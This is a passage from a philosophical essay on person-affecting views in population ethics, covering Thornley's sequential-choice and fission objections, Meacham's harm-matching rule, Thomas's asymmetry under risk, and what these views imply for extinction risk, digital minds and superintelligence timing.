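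Another of Francis's arguments supports the wide verdict on Amy and Bobby. Adam already exists, and we can create either Eve or Steve. Adam at 99 and Eve at 100 seems as good as Adam at 100 and Eve at 99, since the two have only swapped levels. The second outcome is better than Adam at 99 and Steve at 1, because Adam gains and Eve is far better off than Steve. So the first outcome is also better than Adam at 99 and Steve at 1, and the only difference between them is that we create a very happy person instead of a barely happy one.

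The swap is the step to question, because someone who gives extra weight to people who already exist will say that Adam's unit counts for more than Eve's. In a separate paper, *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, Francis warns against simply assuming that differences in who exists don't affect value.

### Deciding about Amy, then about Bobby

Thornley's main objection to the deontic wide view concerns choices made in sequence. In his case, Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first decide, irreversibly, whether to create Amy at welfare level 1. We then decide whether to create Bobby at 100. The view seems to permit either option each time, because each choice is between creating one person with a good life and creating no one. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby in a single choice, which the view forbids.

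*Permissive* wide views always allow this sequence. Thornley's objection to them uses two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from existing. On a permissive view, we may pull one and then the other. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we can only pull both or neither, we are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and pulling both is wrong. It is strange that tying the levers together makes pulling both wrong when the effects on Amy and Bobby are the same.

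*Restrictive* wide views never allow the sequence, and they make our duties depend on choices we may have made long ago. To advise a friend on whether to have a child, we have to know about the children they had or declined to have before. Suppose they once declined to have a child who would have had a welfare of 101. A restrictive view forbids them to have a child with a welfare of 100 now, however many years have passed, even though that child would have a wonderful life.

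*Intermediate* views are meant to avoid both results by making the verdict depend on what the person knew or intended. On such a view, the sequence might be wrong only if we foresaw the second choice when we created Amy, or only if we already intended to decline Bobby. This avoids the odd verdict when the friend had no idea that another chance would come, but the verdict is just as odd if the friend foresaw it. Thornley also doubts that intentions ever affect whether an act is permissible, as opposed to how much we should blame the person who does it.

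He then argues that no deontic wide view can avoid both kinds of dependence. Suppose neither tying the levers nor our past choices can affect what is permissible.

1. When the levers are tied, pulling both is wrong, because we are choosing Amy over Bobby.
2. Tying makes no difference, so pulling both is also wrong when the levers are separate.
3. So if we have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
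4. Past choices make no difference, so it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one.
5. Pulling the right lever means declining to create Bobby, so we must create Bobby even when the alternative is to create no one.

The last line contradicts the permission to create no one. A supporter of the deontic wide view must therefore either find a flaw in the proof or accept that permissibility depends on the tying or on past choices.

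The third line is the most open to challenge, because a sequence of acts can be wrong even if its last act is not. St Jules proposes that we judge whole plans before we begin. A plan that ends with only Amy is wrong as long as we could still follow one that ends with only Bobby, whether or not anyone has tied the levers. Once we have created Amy, no available plan ends with only Bobby, so we may decline to create him, and any mistake we made came earlier.

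Meacham's rule gives both of these verdicts, depending on what we count as an option. Declining to create Bobby does no harm if we judge that choice alone, because Amy exists either way, we match her with herself, and her welfare is 1 in both outcomes. But if we compare all four plans available at the start, creating only Amy does 99 units of harm, because we match her with Bobby in the outcome where only he exists. The other three plans, creating no one, only Bobby, or both, do no harm. Meacham defines permissibility relative to a person at a time, so his theory is consistent with both results, but it doesn't settle which one should guide someone who has just created Amy.

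Someone might create Amy while undecided about Bobby. This seems permissible, since creating both is a harmless plan. If they later decline to create Bobby, that is permissible too. They have then carried out the forbidden plan of creating only Amy without acting wrongly at any point.

St Jules answers that we should bind ourselves in advance to creating Bobby if we create Amy. He compares this to a case of Parfit's in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the driver can foresee that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. A hitchhiker who cannot bind himself to pay will be left in the desert.

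Thornley replies that the hitchhiker has a reason to bind himself because doing so is best for him. Binding ourselves to create Bobby does not benefit Amy. If it is better for Bobby, that seems to be because existing is better for him than not existing, and then it is hard to see why we may decline to create him when Amy is not involved. St Jules says that binding ourselves is better "for people" in a wide sense, without being better for either Amy or Bobby. This is consistent, but it relies on a comparison between different people's lives that nobody has yet explained. Frick's Selection Requirement had the same weak point.

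If we cannot commit in advance, Thornley's dilemma returns once Amy exists. If we must then create Bobby, our past choice affects what we may do now. If we need not, we may pull the levers one after the other, but not when they are tied together. St Jules accepts the second result and doesn't find it very objectionable, since tying the levers changes our options.

The philosopher Olle Risberg makes a related suggestion that tying matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley answers with a case in which four buttons create only Amy, only Bobby, both, or neither. Risberg's explanation implies that we may press the button that creates only Amy. This does not strictly contradict the wide view, but it goes against its spirit. Judging plans by Meacham's rule avoids this problem, because under that rule pressing this button does 99 units of harm.

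Lukas Gloor, also commenting on Thornley's post, questions the demand for a single theory that says what is best for both existing and possible people. He thinks people may care mainly about those who exist or are sure to exist, provided they don't disregard the interests of possible people altogether. If Amy and Bobby did not know which of them would have the better life, they might favour creating both, neither, or only the happier one, but neither would ask for only the one with a welfare of 1 to be created. Gloor therefore considers it careless to create Amy when we could as easily have created Bobby, but not "99 units bad". If having a child with a better life would require waiting fifteen years, he thinks waiting would be commendable but not obligatory.

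This partly explains why foresight and effort matter, since both affect whether someone was careless. But Gloor's standard is about how much consideration a person shows, and it rests on his view that there are no objective facts about what is valuable. Someone who thinks Clare must wait because of how the two lives would go will want a different explanation.

The latest version of *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* presents Two-Shot Non-Identity as a trilemma for wide views, alongside a trilemma for narrow views. The narrow trilemma starts with the choice between creating Amy at 1 and creating Bobby at 100, then adds a third option, creating both at 10. Narrow views must then accept one of three results. They can permit creating only Amy, although she and Bobby could both have had 10. They can permit creating both, although Bobby could have had 100. Or they can hold that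 the third option makes it wrong to create only Amy, although the third option is itself wrong. Meacham's view avoids all three results in this case, because it requires creating Bobby whether or not the third option is available. But when Even rules out Mixed, the view lets one forbidden option rule out another, as in the third result.

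## Applying a wide principle to extinction risk and digital minds

Human extinction would prevent an enormous number of lives from beginning, and wide views disagree about how much that matters. Thornley illustrates the stakes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* with a donation of $4,500. A malaria charity could use it to save a child, who would live seventy more good years. A group working against nuclear war might use it to raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of seventy years each, the second use adds 700 years in expectation, ten times as many as the first.

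Those years count on Parfit's wide principle, because each future life would benefit whoever lived it. If future people would be at least as well off as we are, the collective and individual parts of his principle both imply that extinction is much worse. The two parts can conflict if future lives would be less good. If eight billion people at level 80 were followed by a hundred billion at 50, the total would rise from 640 billion to 5,640 billion, but the average would fall from 80 to about 52. Parfit gave no weights to settle such conflicts, although it is hard to believe that the fall in the average matters more here.

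Meacham's rule gives a very different result. Suppose everyone now alive will live out their lives as usual whatever we do, and our choice affects only what happens afterwards.

| Future | Total welfare of future people | Harm on Meacham's rule |
|---|---|---|
| No future people | 0 | 0 |
| Ten billion people at 50 | 500 billion | 400 billion |
| A different ten billion at 90 | 900 billion | 0 |

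The people at 50 have counterparts at 90, so each is 40 below their peak, while an empty future harms nobody. The rule therefore permits the best future and the empty one, but forbids the one with people at 50. An actual catastrophe would also kill billions of living people, which the rule counts as a great harm, but it gives no weight to the absence of everyone who would have come later.

This has an awkward consequence when humanity's survival requires any sacrifice. Thornley describes a case, which he credits to a referee, in which there will be no future generations unless he endures the small pain of scratching his finger. Meacham's rule forbids the scratch because it does a tiny harm, whereas a peaceful end to humanity does none.

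The rule can still demand sacrifices for the sake of better future lives, but only when an empty future is not an option. Suppose the future at 90 would lower the welfare of each of the eight billion people now alive by one unit, while the other two futures would leave it unchanged. Choosing the future at 90 would then do 8 billion units of harm, while choosing the future at 50 would do 400 billion. We must therefore make the sacrifice if those are the only options, but if an empty future is also an option, we must choose that, because it would do no harm.

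### Adding uncertainty

Real decisions mostly change the probabilities of different futures. Thomas (2019) points out in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* that existing theories of the procreation asymmetry hardly covered risk. He proposes three principles for turning a risky choice into a risk-free one.

The first principle applies to each person separately. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, Adam gets 10 under one option and 5 under the other, and if it lands tails, he gets 0 under the first and 20 under the second. The principle says that swapping Adam's heads and tails results, while keeping everyone else's prospects the same, doesn't change what we ought to do. The second principle says that, once we fix how the coin lands, it matters only how many people face each pair of results, not who they are. The third says that replacing each person with the same number of clones,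 each with that person's prospects, makes no difference either.

Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's verdicts in risk-free cases determine its verdicts under risk. If we maximise total welfare when there is no risk, we must maximise expected total welfare when there is. Less obviously, if we maximise average welfare when there is no risk, we must maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people when there is. If a fair coin toss leads to either one person at welfare 100 or ninety-nine people at 0, the expected average is 50, but Thomas's ratio is 50 divided by 50, or 1.

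Egalitarians have reason to resist the first principle. In a comment under Pablo's 2019 post *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, Michael St Jules compares two gambles on a coin toss. The first will leave either Adam or Eve worse off than the other, while the second will leave them equally well off however the coin lands. Each person's prospects are the same in both, so the gambles are equivalent under the principle, although only the first is sure to end in inequality.

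Thomas uses the theorem to build several theories, some narrow and some wide. The one he presents in most detail is both wide and "hard", meaning that we may not create people if doing so makes those who will exist anyway worse off. To compare two options, we first add up the effects on people who exist in both. We then take an equal number of people unique to each option and compare how well off they are. If one option has people left over, their welfare counts only if their lives would be bad overall.

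Treating the leftover people as a group makes this view more tolerant than Meacham's. Suppose a future would contain 9.9 billion people at 80 and 100 million at −50. Meacham's rule counts 5 billion units of harm, so it requires an empty future unless living people would lose more than that. Thomas notes that reasoning from complaints favours extinction in this way, since any long future will contain some bad lives, but he doesn't find it compelling. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives may justify continuing the species despite the bad ones, though they can't require us to do so.

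To apply Thomas's wide, hard view under risk, we use expected numbers and expected welfare in the same formula. Suppose one policy guarantees a future of ten billion people at 50, and another gives an even chance of ten billion different people at 90 or nobody. The expected numbers are ten billion and five billion. If we share welfare evenly among the possible people, the first policy has five billion extra people, whose lives are good and so count for nothing. The remaining five billion would have 50 under the first policy and 90 under the second. The view therefore requires the gamble on extinction, provided it doesn't affect anyone now alive. Parfit's collective principle, applied to expected totals, favours the safe policy, which has a total of 500 billion compared with 450 billion for the gamble. The example is not Thomas's, but anyone who adopts his view has to address it.

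Thomas concludes, more modestly, that the asymmetry makes preventing extinction less important because it removes the requirement to add good lives, but that many versions still require the present generation to make sacrifices to improve future lives. He thinks a great many views, including narrow ones, would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. Even if we prevent a bad life by arranging for someone else to exist, we avoid a complaint that the person living it would have had.

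### More minds or better minds

Minds run on computer hardware could make these questions more pressing, because we might create them quickly and to order. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) describes several ways in which such minds could gain more welfare than humans from the same resources. People could copy them as easily as other software, and running one might cost far less than supporting a human body. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than we do, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year.

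Digital minds might also have more intense pleasures than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave us stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers would not have to preserve that imbalance in digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary".

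If good new lives have value, failing to create super-beneficiaries could waste most of the future's potential value. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a strict view, which holds that we have duties only to existing people, we need not create super-beneficiaries, and must not if doing so would harm existing people. They expect most people to reject this view because of its implications for climate change. On asymmetric views, we should make large sacrifices to avoid creating digital minds with terrible lives. Some of these views also require the future's net welfare to be above zero, which might mean creating happy minds to offset miserable ones.

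These arguments concern whether to create such minds. Once they exist, person-affecting views no longer give us a reason to discount them, and their claims on resources could be much stronger than ours. Nicholas Agar uses a similar point to argue against creating "posthumans". Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 percent of all resources. Measured by total welfare, this would be almost as good as giving everything to the digital minds, and humans could still be far richer than they are now.

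Shulman and Bostrom don't apply Parfit's wide principle or Meacham's matching to extinction risk or digital minds. The examples below extend those rules, and Thomas's, to new cases. The philosophers who proposed the rules have not endorsed the results.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two kinds of outweighing. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than one human, or a crowd of digital minds might have a stronger claim only because there are so many of them. Wide views differ on whether numbers matter in this second way. Suppose we can create either one digital mind with a wellbeing of 100 or 1,000 others with a wellbeing of 60 each. Parfit's collective principle favours the thousand, whose total is 60,000, and his individual principle favours the one. On Meacham's rule, one of the thousand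 has a counterpart at 100 and is therefore 40 below their peak, while the other 999 have no counterpart. Creating the thousand does 40 units of harm and creating the one does none, so we must create the one. The harm would still be 40 if there were ten billion minds at 60. On this view, adding more copies therefore does not strengthen the case for the larger group, but making each mind happier does.

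### A child or a machine

Suppose a couple can have a human child with 80 units of welfare, create a digital mind with 1,000, or create no one. Meacham's matching conditions make no exception for people of different kinds, so the child's counterpart is the digital mind, and having the child does 920 units of harm. The other two options do none, so having the child is impermissible. This would be true even if the couple longed for a child and would each lose 20 units by not having one, because that harm would total only 40 units. If they could create both the child and the digital mind, that would be permissible, because the child would then count as an extra person.

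Few people will accept this. The obvious fix is to match humans only with humans, which has some support. Lewis's counterparts resemble each other, and a digital mind with a welfare of 1,000 might have very little in common with a child. Hare's description "their child" might not fit the digital mind either.

But Meacham already matches strangers who have nothing in common except that each would exist, so he can't easily appeal to resemblance here. The restriction would also bring back the non-identity problem for machines. Suppose we could create either a mind with welfare of 10 or a mind of a very different design with welfare of 1,000. If the two designs counted as different kinds, we would be permitted to create the worse-off mind. The line between kinds also has no obvious place. A detailed simulation of a human brain is close to a human mind, and engineers could alter it in small steps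 until it was nothing like one. At some step, the harm of having a child instead of creating the digital mind would fall from hundreds of units to zero.

Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle on which two beings have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. This counts against treating carbon and silicon minds differently because of their material, but it doesn't support matching a child with a mind that works in a completely different way. A better way to permit the couple to have their child is to say that parents may sometimes choose less than the best, and to drop the rule that we must always minimise harm. That would also weaken the verdict on Clare, unless the permission depends on how much the parents would have to sacrifice.

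### A few bad lives among many copies

Suppose a company can run either no copies of a digital mind or 1,000, of which 990 will each have a welfare of 60 and ten will each have −20. Running them gives a total of 59,200, so Parfit's collective principle favours it. Meacham's rule forbids it because the ten bad lives amount to 200 units of harm, and would forbid it even if only one copy had a bad life. On Thomas's wide, hard view, the company may run them because the group's welfare is positive overall.

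Such mixtures are a realistic worry. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn in *Digital Minds* that even a society that treats digital minds decently in personal dealings might not extend those norms to training. Because training takes so much computing power, it may largely determine how well these minds' lives go.

Another danger is that people will create digital minds in order to use them. A reader called Stijn, commenting under Pablo's post, gives an example with three outcomes:

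- One existing person has a welfare of 100.
- That person has 400, and there are a thousand new people at 0.
- The thousand new people have 1 each, and the first person has −100.

If adding good lives has no value in itself, the second outcome beats the first by 300, the third beats the second by 500, and the first beats the third by 200. Thomas suggests resolving such cycles with methods from voting theory. One of them, the beatpath method, overrides the weakest of these three results and so selects the third outcome, in which the only person who had to exist is miserable. St Jules agrees, and adds that this happens only if the second outcome is available, for example because we could create artificial sentient beings and exploit them for our benefit. Meacham's rule avoids this result by selecting the first outcome, which has the least harm (300, compared with 1,000 in the second and 500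 in the third).

### When one person becomes two

All these examples assume we can tell which person is which. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If someone copies a program to two new machines and erases the original, the copies have equal claims to be its continuation. Meacham's conditions allow only one of them to be matched with the original, and favour whichever match does the least harm. The other copy counts as an extra person, although it remembers the same life and had the same hopes.

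Thornley's main argument is about this kind of fission. In his example, adapted from Parfit, surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body, producing two people, Lefty and Righty. Each has her memories, and her stream of consciousness continues into both. If Anna never splits, she will have a welfare of 80. If she splits, she will have 70 beforehand, and Lefty and Righty will have 100 each afterwards. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are "extra" people whose good lives don't count in the usual way.

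If both are extra, a hard view forbids the split because Anna loses ten units. But the split seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, she would have everything that matters in survival, and it is difficult to see how Righty surviving too could make things worse for her. Treating only one of them as extra is arbitrary when the halves are exactly alike.

A compromise is to count each at half weight, perhaps because it is indeterminate which one is extra. Thornley tests this with another set of options.

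| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty afterwards | Righty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

At half weight, the equal split is worth 10 plus 60, or 70, so a hard view requires Anna not to split. But the unequal split seems better for her than not splitting, because she and Lefty together have 100, and Righty's decent life doesn't reduce that. The equal split seems better still, since it has more total welfare, distributed more fairly. Meacham's rule has the same difficulty when the choice is between no split and the equal split. If we count Anna's earlier welfare as part of each continuer's life, the matched person has 70 instead of 80, so the rule forbids a split that seems good for her.

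The remaining answer is that neither Lefty nor Righty is extra, so both count in full. We can then be required to add good lives by splitting people. If we add up welfare, it would be better to split a population with wonderful lives repeatedly, until vast numbers of people had lives barely worth living. Thornley also imagines humans who reproduce by splitting every seventy years. If we combine this answer with expected values, the present generation would have to give up nearly everything good in their lives to raise the chance of a long and happy future by about eight in ten million. Person-affecting views seemed attractive partly because they avoided such demands.

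One reply is that splitting benefits the people who split, so these conclusions are less repugnant than the originals. Thornley doubts this helps much. He thinks someone facing an enormous sacrifice for a tiny chance of success would find little comfort in knowing that their own continuers might enjoy the benefits. Intuitions about this case may well differ, and he admits he has run out of arguments about it. The dilemma is a serious problem for views that rely on matching or on who exists anyway. It doesn't affect Parfit's wide principle, which counts everyone's benefits in full, but that principle already has the problems Thornley says the other views would face.

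Shulman makes a related point about narrow views, which count only people who will exist whatever we do. Those people's interests could be vast, because advanced technology might let people now alive live extremely long lives, perhaps with their minds running much faster. If their copies also counted as people who exist anyway, that population could grow without limit. But if a person who splits dies and is replaced by two new people, copying changes little.

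### Timing and the present debate

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) shows how much life extension can matter. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, so his view is not a wide one, and he leaves out digital minds. In his simplest model, people have forty more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it doesn't kill them. Launching it at once increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate universal death is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than forty. When waiting can make the technology safer, many versions of his model favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

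Moving to a wide view need not make this gamble less attractive. The earlier choice between a safe future at 50 and an even chance of a future at 90 has the same form, and Thomas's wide, hard view required the gamble. With those numbers, and setting aside people now alive, it would require the gamble at any risk short of certain extinction. Parfit's collective principle, applied to expected totals, would accept a risk of up to about 44 percent if waiting were impossible. The result depends mostly on whether a view counts the lives that extinction would prevent.

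Researchers still dispute whether machines can have welfare. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some current systems may have it, and compares harming them to pressing a button that pays ten dollars but has a 10 percent chance of torturing a real person. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent calls current architectures "very probably welfare-irrelevant", but another thinks catastrophic decisions about AI welfare are reasonably likely in the 2030s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050, though this estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

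Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience in *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that someone would create one by 2050. The experts disagreed about whether the welfare of such minds would be positive overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. They gave a moratorium on creating such minds until 2040 a mean rating of 5.1 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only eight of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already considered digital minds important.

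Some of the experts' reasons depend on population ethics, although they weren't asked about it. One objection was that a temporary ban might become permanent, which would be a great loss if it would be very good for digital minds to exist. Parfit's principle supports that worry, but on the deontic wide view we have no duty to create them. One reason in favour of a ban was that it would give us time to design happier minds. This choice resembles Clare's. The minds we could create now might have a welfare of 50, and different minds created after 2040 might have 90. Waiting would not make any particular mind better off, so on a narrow view the difference gives us no reason to wait. On a wide view it gives us a reason, provided the early minds would take the place of the later ones, for instance by using up scarce hardware. If we could create both, Meacham's rule would treat the early minds as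 extra people and permit us to create them as long as their lives were good and nobody else was worse off as a result.
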